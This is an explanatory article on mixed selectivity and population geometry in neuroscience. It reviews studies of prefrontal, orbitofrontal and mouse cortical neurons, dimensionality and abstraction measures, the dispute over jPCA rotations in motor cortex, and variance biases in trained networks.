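The untidy motor cells that Fetz wanted to keep have many counterparts in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that animals use to plan and follow rules. A single prefrontal cell might respond to a picture, the current rule and the animal's next movement. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) say that a neuron has *mixed selectivity* if its activity depends on more than one of the variables the experimenter has defined, and that this is emerging as the norm in many brain areas. Several of them had earlier argued that mixing makes a population of neurons more useful to the cells that receive its signals.

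### Two variables and four conditions

Suppose an animal sees a shape that is either red (*a* = 1) or black (*a* = 0), and either a circle (*b* = 1) or a square (*b* = 0). A neuron has *pure selectivity* if its firing depends on only one of these variables, as in *r* = *a*. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if its firing is a weighted sum of both, such as *r* = 2*a* + *b*. It has *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if no weighted sum reproduces its responses.

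A neuron with *r* = *ab*, which fires only for red circles, has nonlinear mixed selectivity. Changing black to red raises its response to a circle by 1 but doesn't change its response to a square, whereas in a weighted sum the change would have the same effect for every shape.

| Shape | Neuron 1: *a* | Neuron 2: *b* | Neuron 3: *ab* | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
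| Red square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Black circle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is *exclusive-or*, or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. The sarcasm code in the opening section had the same form. Suppose a downstream cell must fire only for the red square and the black circle, but can only fire when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold *θ*. If its only inputs are neurons 1 and 2, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the red square requires *w*₁ > *θ* and the black circle requires *w*₂ > *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. To stay silent for the red circle, the cell also needs *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*. Both can hold only if *θ* is negative, but then the cell also fires for the black square, whose total is 0. Adding linear mixed neurons doesn't help, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of *a* and *b*.

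With neuron 3, the task is easy. The weights 1, 1 and −2 give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the 0s from the 1s.

In activation space, neurons 1 and 2 place the four shapes at the corners of a square. Neuron 3 moves one corner out of the plane, which turns the square into a triangular pyramid and raises the dimensionality from two to three. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four shapes. A flat boundary can produce 14 of them from the square (all but XOR and its opposite) and all 16 from the pyramid. Extra neurons must differ from one another to keep adding dimensions, since a thousand copies of neuron 3 add only one.

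Kaufman and colleagues explain that the nonlinear mixing behind this flexibility can also make a code more sensitive to noise, and that a decoder that has learned to tell red from black among squares may fail on circles. This kind of mixing differs from superposition, in which a network has more features to represent than neurons, because the example here has three neurons and only two variables.

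### A cell that the standard test misses

To find out whether a neuron is selective for colour, a physiologist usually compares its average response to red shapes with its average response to black ones. A fourth neuron could compute XOR by itself, responding with 1 to the red square and the black circle, and with 0 to the red circle and the black square. Its average response would be 0.5 for each colour and each shape, so this kind of test would find it selective for neither. A physiologist who kept only selective cells would drop the one neuron that could do the downstream cell's job alone.

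The remedy is to test for an interaction between the variables as well as for each variable's separate effect. This is simple with two variables, but *V* binary variables have 2^*V* − *V* − 1 possible interactions. Three variables have 4 and ten have 1,013, so in practice analysts have to choose which to test.

The labels "pure" and "mixed" also depend on which variables the analyst chooses. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. It looks mixed, but a physiologist who had started with the value of the action might call it pure. Dimensionality avoids this problem because it depends on where the points lie, whatever the variables are called, though it still depends on which conditions the experimenter included.

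Mixed selectivity can be an artefact of the analysis. The earlier regression gave weight to direction as well as force in a motor cell that followed only force, which would suggest linear mixed selectivity where there is none. Careless regression therefore makes a population look more mixed than it is, while selecting cleanly tuned cells has the opposite effect.

### Prefrontal cells in a memory task

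In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues tested whether real neurons mix variables in this useful way, using recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Melissa Warden and Earl Miller had made the recordings while the monkeys remembered two objects in order. The first object was one of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. After a delay, the monkeys took one of two tests, which were given in separate blocks of trials. In the recognition test, they saw a new sequence and let go of a bar if it matched the old one. In the recall test, they looked at the two objects in the right order. The four first objects, three second objects and two tests made 24 conditions.

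Many of the cells had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in recall blocks and only after one particular first object. Describing such a cell as "prefers object A" would leave out how its response depends on the task and the order of the objects.

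The team then tested whether the population carried information that the standard test would miss. They removed each neuron's ordinary selectivity for the type of test by adding noise that made its average responses in recognition and recall equal while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They then tried to decode the type of test from the population. Early in the trial, the decoder performed at chance. As the monkeys saw more objects, its accuracy rose towards that of the intact population, which had peaked near 100 per cent. Accuracy also rose as the decoder read more neurons. The team found similar results when they decoded the two objects, and when they subtracted the linear part of each neuron's mixed selectivity instead of adding noise.

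The experiment shows that the information survives in the population, but not that one downstream neuron could read it perfectly in that form. If two groups of conditions have equal averages in every neuron, they have equal averages in every weighted sum of neurons. A single threshold therefore cannot separate the groups without error, since that would require all of one group's sums to lie above all of the other's. It can still do better than chance, just as a threshold on neurons 1 and 2 can get three of the four shapes right on XOR. A decoder that combines several thresholds can do better again, for example by working out which of the 24 conditions a trial belongs to and then reporting that condition's type of test.

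The intact recordings support a stronger claim about single downstream neurons. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to assign a yes or a no to 24 conditions. The team estimated how many of these a linear classifier could learn, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality. It reached 24, the maximum, for the recorded cells, but stayed below 8, or fewer than 256 classifications, for simulated pure cells with the same amount of noise. The simulated figure is low because a variable with *n* values needs at most *n* − 1 axes, so pure cells can fill only 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 dimensions here, however many cells there are. Linear mixed cells have the same limit.

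Rigotti's team ruled out another possible explanation for the high dimensionality, that it came from 24 kinds of very specialised cell, each firing in a single condition. The cells were active in too many conditions, and the most specialised ones contributed little.

Two features of the method matter for interpreting the maximum. First, the neurons came from different sessions, so the team combined them into an artificial population. They expanded it beyond 237 neurons by relabelling, so that a cell's responses to objects A, B, C and D became a new cell's responses to B, D, A and C. This assumes that the prefrontal cortex treats the four objects much alike, although the team checked that the relabelled cells added no artificial dimensions. Second, the measure counts every dimension equally, however small. With enough neurons to average out the noise, a classifier can use even slight departures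 from linearity, so a value of 24 means that the nonlinear mixing was diverse, but not necessarily strong.

The best evidence that the mixing matters for behavior comes from the monkeys' errors. Only the recall test, which has 12 conditions, produced enough errors to analyze, with enough error trials for 121 neurons. The dimensionality of these neurons' activity was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. But a decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the prefrontal cells still encoded the objects. The difference in dimensionality remained when the team subtracted the linear part of the cells' selectivity, but became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

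Decoding only the objects' identities would have revealed nothing wrong on the trials where the monkeys failed. However, the fall in dimensionality may not have caused the errors. A monkey that stops paying attention might make a mistake and also have more erratic activity, which would disrupt nonlinear mixing first. Rigotti and colleagues suggest that variation unrelated to the task may be responsible. They ruled out differences in firing rate, number of trials and the variability of single neurons, but only an experiment that directly changes the nonlinear mixing could establish that monkeys need it. In 2022 Kaufman and colleagues were still calling for such experiments.

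### Do neurons come in categories?

Even if most neurons are mixed, they might share a few standard mixtures. Their activity can be arranged in a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. Rigotti's team studied the columns, each of which is the population's pattern of activity in one condition. If we treat each row as a point instead, neurons with similar responses lie close together. The population is *categorical* if these points form distinct clusters and *category-free* if they form one continuous cloud.

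Whether neurons are mixed is separate from whether they form categories. If half the cells respond as *a* + *b* and the other half as *a* − *b*, every cell is mixed, but the cells still fall into two distinct categories. Kaufman and colleagues describe a real example in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps animals weigh rewards. The cells formed clear clusters, but researchers could decode every task variable from every cluster.

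In 2014, David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland recorded from the parietal cortex of rats and found no categories of neurons. The rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both came at a high or a low rate. For each neuron, the researchers measured the angles between its response profile and those of the neurons most similar to it, and compared them with the angles expected if neurons mixed the variables at random. If the neurons fell into categories, the angles would have been smaller than random mixing predicts, but they were not.

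Five years later, *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reported the opposite for the rat orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers trained rats on a task that combined a perceptual judgement with differences in reward, and grouped the neurons by their responses without first specifying what they might encode. Each group's response profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. The neurons that send their output to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain involved in choosing actions, encoded only the integrated value of the choice. This finding is especially persuasive because the researchers identified those cells by their connections, not their responses.

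Onken, Xie and colleagues also found categories among 1,008 neurons recorded from two monkeys (*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, 2019). The monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices, and the categories corresponded to the value of each juice on offer, the value of the chosen juice, and which juice the monkey chose.

### How both results could arise

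The difference in statistical tests doesn't explain the disagreement, because each group used the test that made its own conclusion harder to reach. Raposo's team used PAIRS, which compares the neurons with a cloud of points that is equally wide in all directions. If neurons respond more strongly to choice than to sound, their cloud is stretched, and PAIRS can detect structure even when there are no clusters. Hirokawa's team used a version called ePAIRS, which compares the neurons with a stretched cloud and so makes categories harder to find.

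A failure to find categories may still reflect a lack of data, because measurement error blurs clusters. Suppose half the cells have a true weight of 0 on some variable and half have a weight of 1. If the errors in the estimated weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 or more, the distribution of estimates has one peak instead of two. Kaufman and colleagues warn that tests for categories also lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows, and recommend that researchers calculate what size of effect their test could have detected.

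The choice of variables can create false categories or hide real ones. The monkey researchers had measured how well each of two candidate variables predicted each response, then subtracted one *R*² from the other. If few responses had a difference near zero, they concluded that the variables belonged to distinct categories. Onken and colleagues showed how this method fails, using invented data with one round cluster and one long, curved cluster whose responses were spread evenly along it. An analyst who mistakenly places a variable at each end of the curved cluster, and a third in the round one, finds a gap between the two ends and reports two categories where there is one continuum. An analyst who places one variable in the round cluster and another at one end of the curved cluster finds no gap and misses the two real clusters.

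Their new method therefore clusters the responses before it uses any variables. It scales every response to the same length, groups the responses by position alone, and then finds the set of candidate variables that produces the most similar grouping. This is a clear improvement, though the clustering algorithm, *k*-means, will divide any cloud of points into as many groups as the analyst requests. Each point in the analysis was the activity of one neuron in one time window. The 1,008 neurons produced 2,047 points, so one neuron could in principle fall into different categories at different moments.

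An experimenter's task can create categories as well. Suppose each cell responds as *r* = *a* cos *φ* + *b* sin *φ*, with the angle *φ* spread evenly over the full circle. Every mixture of *a* and *b* is then equally common, so the population has no categories. Now suppose the task varies only *a*. Each cell's response then varies only through *a* cos *φ*, and once the analyst scales the responses to the same length, the cells differ only in whether they rise or fall as *a* increases. The task was too simple, and together with a routine step in the analysis it created two perfect categories.

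That leaves the possibility that brain areas really differ. Parietal cells may serve many purposes, while orbitofrontal cells may send particular variables to particular targets, as the striatal result suggests. But differences between areas cannot explain everything, because Onken and colleagues were partly responding to an earlier study of the same area, the primate orbitofrontal cortex, that found no categories. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a workshop on the question at a 2023 conference, where the vehemence of the argument surprised Lorenzo Posani, one of the organisers.

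### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

Posani and his colleagues wanted to compare brain areas while holding the species, the task and the analysis constant, so they used recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on the same task. An image appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn a drop of water. In some blocks of trials the image appears on the left 80 per cent of the time, and in others 20 per cent.

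*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a 2024 preprint by Posani, Wang and colleagues, covers 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse brain. The researchers used regression to estimate how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables: the type of block, the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice, its outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. These eight estimates made each neuron a point in a space with eight axes. The researchers left out neurons whose activity the regression predicted poorly, then regions with fewer than 50 neurons remaining, which left about twenty regions for the test of categories.

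For each region they ran *k*-means and calculated a silhouette score, which is high when neurons lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. Because *k*-means finds clusters in any data, they repeated the procedure many times on artificial neurons drawn from a single Gaussian with the same number of neurons, mean and covariance as the real data. They called a region categorical only if its score was significantly higher than the artificial scores, after correcting for testing many regions. This comparison was necessary because some of the groups visible by eye in the primary visual cortex also appeared in the artificial data.

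Three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that receives touch from the forelimb. Regions further from the senses were generally less clustered, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between clustering and position in the cortical hierarchy. The trend was almost the same (−0.62) when the researchers replaced the eight regression weights with average firing rates in 16 conditions. In the primary visual cortex, one group of cells mostly followed the whiskers and another mostly followed the type of block, so these results don't support a return to the textbook feature detector.

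Clear categories also appeared when the researchers pooled neurons from several motor and touch regions that had each failed the test, and when they analyzed the whole cortex. They did not appear in pooled prefrontal regions. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani compares this to a map of voters' opinions, where clear clusters of people who vote alike are visible from a distance but opinions look mixed close up.

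The preprint also connects the rows of the activity table to its columns. If the neurons form *k* perfect clusters, they behave like *k* large neurons and cannot fill more than *k* dimensions. For looser clusters, the researchers derived an upper limit on an effective number of dimensions, in which small ones count for less:

*D* = *M* *k*(1 + *σ*²)² / (1 + *M* + *k*(1 + *σ*²)²)

Here *M* is the number of conditions that the region distinguishes and *σ* measures how widely the neurons in a cluster are spread. With 16 conditions and four perfect clusters (*σ* = 0), the limit is about 3, and it rises to nearly 8 when *σ* is 1. In the real regions, less clustering also went with higher dimensionality.

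In almost every region, linear decoders could also make more than 90 per cent of the possible divisions of the conditions, but this result needs more careful interpretation. The researchers first merged any conditions that a decoder could not tell apart, which left as few as 5 of the original 16 in one touch region and all 16 in a motor region. They then counted a division as separable if the decoder reached 65 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. Merging removes the most obvious failures in advance, but it does not guarantee success. For example, four points on a line are all distinct, yet a single threshold can make only one of the three possible divisions into pairs. The result is therefore still informative, but a high score shows only that a decoder can make most of the possible divisions among the conditions a region distinguishes, which may be few.

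*Nature* published the study in July 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*. Europa Press' *Un estudio revela que la mayoría de las neuronas son generalistas* (2026) and the institute's release both presented it as evidence that most neurons are generalists. That claim goes further than the test of categories, which measures whether neurons form clusters, not how many variables each one follows. If a region's neurons formed a single Gaussian cloud stretched far along the whisker axis, they would count as non-categorical even if nearly all of them responded mainly to whisker movement. The test could fail to reject its null hypothesis of a single Gaussian because a region has no categories or because the estimated weights are too noisy to reveal them, and the regression explained on average only 16 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activity. If the estimates were noisier further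 from the senses, that could produce part of the trend.

### What one task leaves open

The researchers regard the task as the study's main limitation because it is fairly simple and the mice had often practised it far more than they needed to. They cite work showing that artificial networks needed distinct groups of units when trained on complex tasks but not on simple ones. A mouse that has to do several things might therefore have categories of neurons that a mouse that only turns a wheel lacks, or at least does not show. Hirokawa's rats had a richer task, which could be one reason for the different results.

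A more recent experiment in mice gives some support to this idea. According to Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks*, Yuma Osako and colleagues (2026) trained mice to judge whether two tones were the same. They found a cluster of neurons in the prefrontal cortex that held the first tone in memory and then, after the second tone, held the planned action instead. Neurons in the parietal cortex appeared to store only the tone. The prefrontal neurons have mixed selectivity because they carry two variables, but they also form a group with a shared function. An analysis that averaged their activity over the whole trial could easily have missed the group.

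The species matters too. The three regions that passed Posani's test are all in the mouse, and the monkey and rat results come from other tasks. Fusi's group is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's at the California Institute of Technology to see whether human neurons give similar results. The most useful recordings would follow the same neurons through several tasks, because a category that disappears when the task changes probably comes from the task.

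## Population geometry and what it takes for granted

If most neurons mix several variables, a list of what each one encodes will be long and hard to use. Many neuroscientists therefore now ask how the conditions of an experiment are arranged in activation space, rather than what each cell encodes. Each condition, such as a red circle, is a point whose coordinates are the neurons' average firing rates. The *geometry* of the code is the distances and angles between these points. The points often lie near the corners of a square or a cube, because experimenters tend to choose variables with two values, but they can form other shapes. For example, the days of the week form a circle in some language models.

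Population geometry doesn't capture differences between neurons that make no difference to a linear decoder. Suppose one neuron's response is proportional to a variable *a* and another's to a variable *b*, with the same scale. If we replace them with neurons that respond in proportion to (*a* − *b*)/√2 and (*a* + *b*)/√2, selectivity goes from pure to mixed, but the points representing the population's responses only rotate. The distances between the points stay the same, and a weighted sum of the responses can still read out *a*.

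### The square and the tetrahedron

Two binary variables give four conditions. The table shows two ways to arrange them, one with two neurons and one with four neurons that each fire in a single condition.

| Condition | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

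On the square, a weighted sum can read out *a* or *b* but not XOR, as in the previous section. Suppose we train a decoder for *a* using only the two conditions where *b* = 0. It learns to output *a* = 1 when the first neuron's activity is above 0.5. If we test it on the two conditions where *b* = 1, it classifies both correctly.

With the tetrahedron, by contrast, a weighted sum can split the four conditions into two pairs in all three possible ways, by *a*, by *b* and by XOR. The weights (−1, 1, −1, 1) read out *a*, (−1, −1, 1, 1) read out *b*, and (−1, 1, 1, −1) read out XOR, each with a threshold of 0. But a decoder for *a* trained only where *b* = 0 learns to subtract the first neuron's activity from the second's. Where *b* = 1, both of those neurons are silent, so the result is 0 for either value of *a* and the decoder performs at chance.

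*Dimensionality* is the number of independent axes needed to place the points. It is two for the square and three for the tetrahedron, whose four firing rates add to 1, so any three determine the fourth. *Cross-condition generalisation* is how well a decoder trained in some conditions works in conditions it has not seen. Here it is perfect for the square and at chance for the tetrahedron. The usual test is much easier because the decoder trains on every condition and only some trials are held back.

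High dimensionality doesn't always rule out generalisation. Suppose we add a weaker version of the previous section's neuron 3 to the square, so that it fires at 0.5 when *a* and *b* are both 1. The weights 1, 1 and −4 now read out XOR, and a decoder for *a* trained where *b* = 0 still works where *b* = 1, and vice versa. However, the XOR readout is less resistant to noise than the readout of *a*, because the widest possible gap between the two groups is about 0.24 for XOR and 1 for *a*.

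### Context in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used these measures on recordings from two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to either release a button or keep holding it. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action reversed for every image, and whether a correct response earned a reward changed for two of them. No cue on the screen marked the change. The monkeys usually got the first image after a switch wrong, but then did better than chance on the others the first time they saw them under the new rules. They seemed to have worked out that the *context* had changed.

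The team recorded 1,378 neurons from the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Context, action and reward defined eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond to the variables the team had in mind. The team tested all 35 and called a variable *abstract* if its cross-condition generalisation was better than a random arrangement of the points would produce.

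Just before an image appeared, decoders could read out most of the 35 divisions in all three areas, but very few generalised. The previous trial's context and reward generalised in all three areas. The previous action generalised only in the two prefrontal areas, although it could also be decoded in the hippocampus. After the image appeared, context could still be decoded from dorsolateral prefrontal activity with about 90 per cent accuracy, but generalisation fell to chance, as it does on the tetrahedron. In the anterior cingulate before the image appeared, decoding was about as accurate, and generalisation was about 80 per cent. An analyst who reported only decoding accuracy would have missed this difference between the two codes.

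The recorded codes were also imperfect cubes. Bernardi and colleagues define *shattering dimensionality* as a decoder's average accuracy over all 35 divisions. It was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the image appeared and almost 0.9 afterwards. They also simulated box-shaped arrangements that generalised as well as the real data, but these scored significantly lower. The real arrangement was therefore more like the square with the extra neuron, which keeps some of the advantages of both shapes.

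The researchers also show that a narrower assumption about geometry would have misled them. A brain area can make context abstract by clustering together all the conditions that share a context. If they had looked only for clusters, they would have concluded that context was abstract only in the hippocampus, since the prefrontal areas used parallel directions instead. To check that their measure could identify the right variables, they trained an artificial network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. They could decode all 35 divisions of the digits into equal halves from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two it was trained to report generalised significantly better than chance.

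The evidence that abstraction matters for behaviour is weaker. When the monkeys made errors, generalisation for context fell by about 11 percentage points in the hippocampus and 7 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points, which in the prefrontal areas is nearly the same drop, but this was not significant because the estimates were about three times as variable. The paper treats this as a contrast between the two measures, but the errors may have disrupted both.

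Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that the test conditions were new only to the decoder. The monkeys had seen all of them many times, so the experiment does not show that an abstract code helps an animal in a new situation.

### A code that changes with learning

Rigotti's recordings linked high dimensionality to correct performance, which seems to conflict with the idea that the prefrontal cortex should simplify. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, suggest that both can be right at different stages of learning. Most experimenters start recording once the animal has mastered the task, but this team recorded from the first session, while two monkeys learned an XOR rule.

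The monkeys saw a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but as they learned, on trials that would not be rewarded they increasingly looked away early. The shapes could also be narrow or broad, which did not affect the reward. That makes eight conditions and, again, 35 divisions.

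The team recorded 376 neurons over all the sessions. In the early sessions, decoders could recover colour, shape and XOR, and the neurons' selectivity looked like a random mixture of the three. By the last sessions, decoding had become worse for colour, shape and width, but not for XOR. Average accuracy over the 35 divisions, the measure of dimensionality, fell, and the share of variance along the largest principal component rose from 47 to 58 per cent. Average accuracy would also fall if every signal had become weaker, but the steady decoding of XOR makes that unlikely.

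Cross-condition generalisation can also reveal that a decoder has learned the wrong variable. Suppose learning had removed everything except the reward signal. A decoder trained to tell blue from green using only squares would make no errors on them, because blue squares are rewarded and green squares are not. It would then get every diamond wrong, because the pairing is reversed. Accuracy well below chance in new conditions therefore suggests that the decoder has learned something other than the intended variable.

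The researchers note that the rise in generalisation for XOR may simply have reflected the monkey's expectation of juice, because XOR and reward were identical in this task. They therefore added a second pair of colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rules, and examined activity before the shape appeared, when no monkey could predict the reward. Decoders could identify the rule a colour signalled as accurately early in learning as late. At first, though, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not tend to distinguish pink from khaki in the same way (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair of colours worked on the other.

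This is good evidence that the arrangement changed while the information stayed the same. It does not show how any individual neuron changed, because the team moved the electrodes before every session to sample new cells. Wójcik and colleagues also think the training schedule may explain the difference from earlier studies. Their monkeys had one rule and a feature that never mattered. Many other laboratories build tasks up in stages or alternate between rules in blocks, so information that is useless at one point becomes useful later, which gives the animal a reason to keep more dimensions.

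### The conditions set a limit

Geometric analysis does not require researchers to decide what each neuron stands for, but they still choose the experimental conditions, each of which supplies one point. Four points can span at most three dimensions and eight can span at most seven, so the task limits the dimensionality researchers can find, however many neurons they record.

In practice the ceiling is often lower still, as Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli argued in 2015. Neurons respond in similar ways to similar conditions, so adding a condition that closely resembles an existing one adds very little. Take the cosine tuning of motor cortex, *r* = *b* + *k* cos(*φ* − *φ*₀). We can rewrite it as

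*r* = *b* + (*k* cos *φ*₀) cos *φ* + (*k* sin *φ*₀) sin *φ*

so every cell's response is a constant plus a weighted sum of the same two functions of direction. If all the cells follow this equation, a thousand of them recorded during reaches in eight directions produce points in a plane. Reaches in eighty directions would produce more points in the same plane.

Time limits dimensionality in a similar way. If a reach lasts 600 milliseconds and firing rates take about 100 milliseconds to change appreciably, each reach supplies roughly six distinct patterns. Multiplying these by the three functions of direction, counting the constant, gives a limit of about 18 dimensions. Gao and Ganguli call this kind of limit the *task complexity*. If the measured dimensionality is far below it, the finding that activity is "low-dimensional" is about the brain, but if the two are close, the finding mainly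 describes the task. In that case, recording more neurons won't help, and only a richer task can show whether the brain area is capable of more.

Comparing dimensionality between experiments with different tasks is therefore risky. Comparing early and late learning is safer, because the eight conditions stayed the same, and so did the ceiling on dimensionality. The choice of conditions also limits claims about abstraction. An experiment can only show that a decoder for context generalises across variables that the experimenter varied, and Bernardi's monkeys saw the same four images throughout.

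### Rotations in motor cortex

The arrangement of conditions can also change from moment to moment, so that each condition traces a path instead of staying at a point. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, argued that these paths could settle the long dispute over what motor cortex encodes. They proposed that motor cortex is a *dynamical system*, which means that its current activity largely determines what its activity does next:

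*ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *u*

Here *x* is the activity of the whole population, *ẋ* is its rate of change and *u* is input from elsewhere. Preparing a reach sets the starting value of *x*, and the activity that follows drives the movement. The neurons may look tuned to direction or speed, but only incidentally.

Researchers looked for rotations in neural activity because animals produce rhythmic movements, such as a leech's swimming, with activity that cycles. Reaching for a target is not rhythmic, so rotations during reaching would be surprising.

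Their method, jPCA, has several steps. The researchers average each neuron's firing rate for each type of reach, then subtract its mean over all the reaches at each moment, which leaves only the activity that differs between reaches. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most, to reduce the population to six dimensions. Finally they fit the equation *ẋ* = *Mx*, but allow only matrices *M* that are skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. In two dimensions this leaves

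d*x*₁/d*t* = −*ωx*₂ and d*x*₂/d*t* = *ωx*₁

A point that obeys these equations always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, so it travels in a circle. Six dimensions can contain three planes of rotation, and the researchers plot the activity in the plane with the fastest rotation.

A skew-symmetric matrix can describe only rotation, so fitting one will find a plane of rotation in almost any data. The evidence therefore has to come from how strong and consistent the rotation is. In nine sets of recordings from four monkeys, neural activity rotated in the same direction for every type of reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. The plane accounted for 28 per cent of the variance on average, and the skew-symmetric matrix fitted nearly as well as an unrestricted one. Consistent rotations did not appear in simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, in simulated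 neurons with a mixture of movement variables adapted from Todorov's model, or in the monkeys' muscle activity.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, offered a much simpler explanation. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, a graph of one against the other is a circle. More generally, neurons that peak one after another in a fixed order will produce curved paths. They reanalysed 218 of the original neurons over 108 types of reach and found such an order, which stayed roughly the same across reaches. They then simulated neurons with no tuning to movement. Each had a single bump of activity, which had a random height and came slightly later than the previous neuron's. jPCA returned circles for these neurons, but not when they all peaked together.

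When the simulated sequence began at the same time in every condition, however, jPCA returned noise, because subtracting the average across conditions removed most of what they shared. The circles appeared once the critics started the sequence later in some conditions or left out the subtraction. The subtraction, which they regard as arbitrary, served its purpose by removing a sequence common to all the reaches. A fixed order is therefore not enough to explain the original result. The reaches must also differ, and an ordinary difference in timing would be enough.

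Lebedev and colleagues also used linear regression to turn the recordings into a figure of eight, though nobody would say that motor cortex computes figures of eight. The regression even worked on types of reach it had not been trained on. The demonstration is memorable, but the comparison with jPCA is not entirely fair. The target curve was the same for every reach, so fitting it required only an estimate of elapsed time. The regression also had a separate weight for each of the 218 neurons, whereas the skew-symmetric matrix that jPCA fits in six dimensions has only 15 free parameters.

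To resolve the dispute, researchers needed to know how much rotation to expect from ordinary data. In 2017 Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, who had helped design jPCA, published a general test for this. They measured how activity in a real recording was correlated across neurons, moments and conditions. They then generated artificial recordings that preserved these correlations but were otherwise as random as possible, and ran the same analysis on them. If the artificial data had rotated just as strongly, the rotations would have been a by-product of smooth, correlated firing. They found significantly stronger structure in the motor cortex recordings than in the artificial ones.

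This result rules out the simplest kind of artefact but not the critics' explanation, because the artificial data do not preserve the delay between one neuron's activity and another's. A real sequence of peaks with varying start times could also pass the test. Passing such a test shows that the data contain something beyond the preserved features, but does not identify it.

Later work has given each side some support. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) used a measure that does not look for rotations. It tests whether a recording is simplest to describe with a few patterns shared across neurons or with a few shared across conditions. Idealised linear models predict the first if the cells follow external variables and the second if the activity drives itself. Every recording from visual cortex was of the first kind,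 and every recording from motor cortex was of the second. jPCA can also give a negative result. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020) applied it to both movements and found clear rotations only for reaching.

However, the rotations do not show where the activity comes from. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) also reports them in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, when monkeys corrected their posture after a push. A circuit that constantly responds to feedback from the arm could therefore produce the same rotations as one that runs by itself. The rotations are probably a real property of the recordings, and tuning to hand velocity alone explains them poorly. But they are much weaker evidence for a particular mechanism than the phrase "rotational dynamics" suggests.

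### Large signals and important signals

jPCA keeps only the six largest principal components, which assumes that the important activity is also the activity that varies most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested that assumption in networks they had trained to compute known features. They trained a small network to report two features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and by the end of training the network reported both perfectly on new strings.

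The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the network's last hidden layer each feature explained. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report over 50 per cent for the easy feature and about 5 per cent for the hard one. This difference doesn't harm the output, because the output layer can give a weak signal a larger weight. If one neuron signals the easy feature with +3 or −3 and another signals the hard feature with +1 or −1, their variances are 9 and 1. The easy feature then accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, but without noise, both features can be read equally well.

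Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. XOR, for example, can be computed as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These need different intermediate steps, so the activity devoted to the hard feature can be spread over several patterns. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first.

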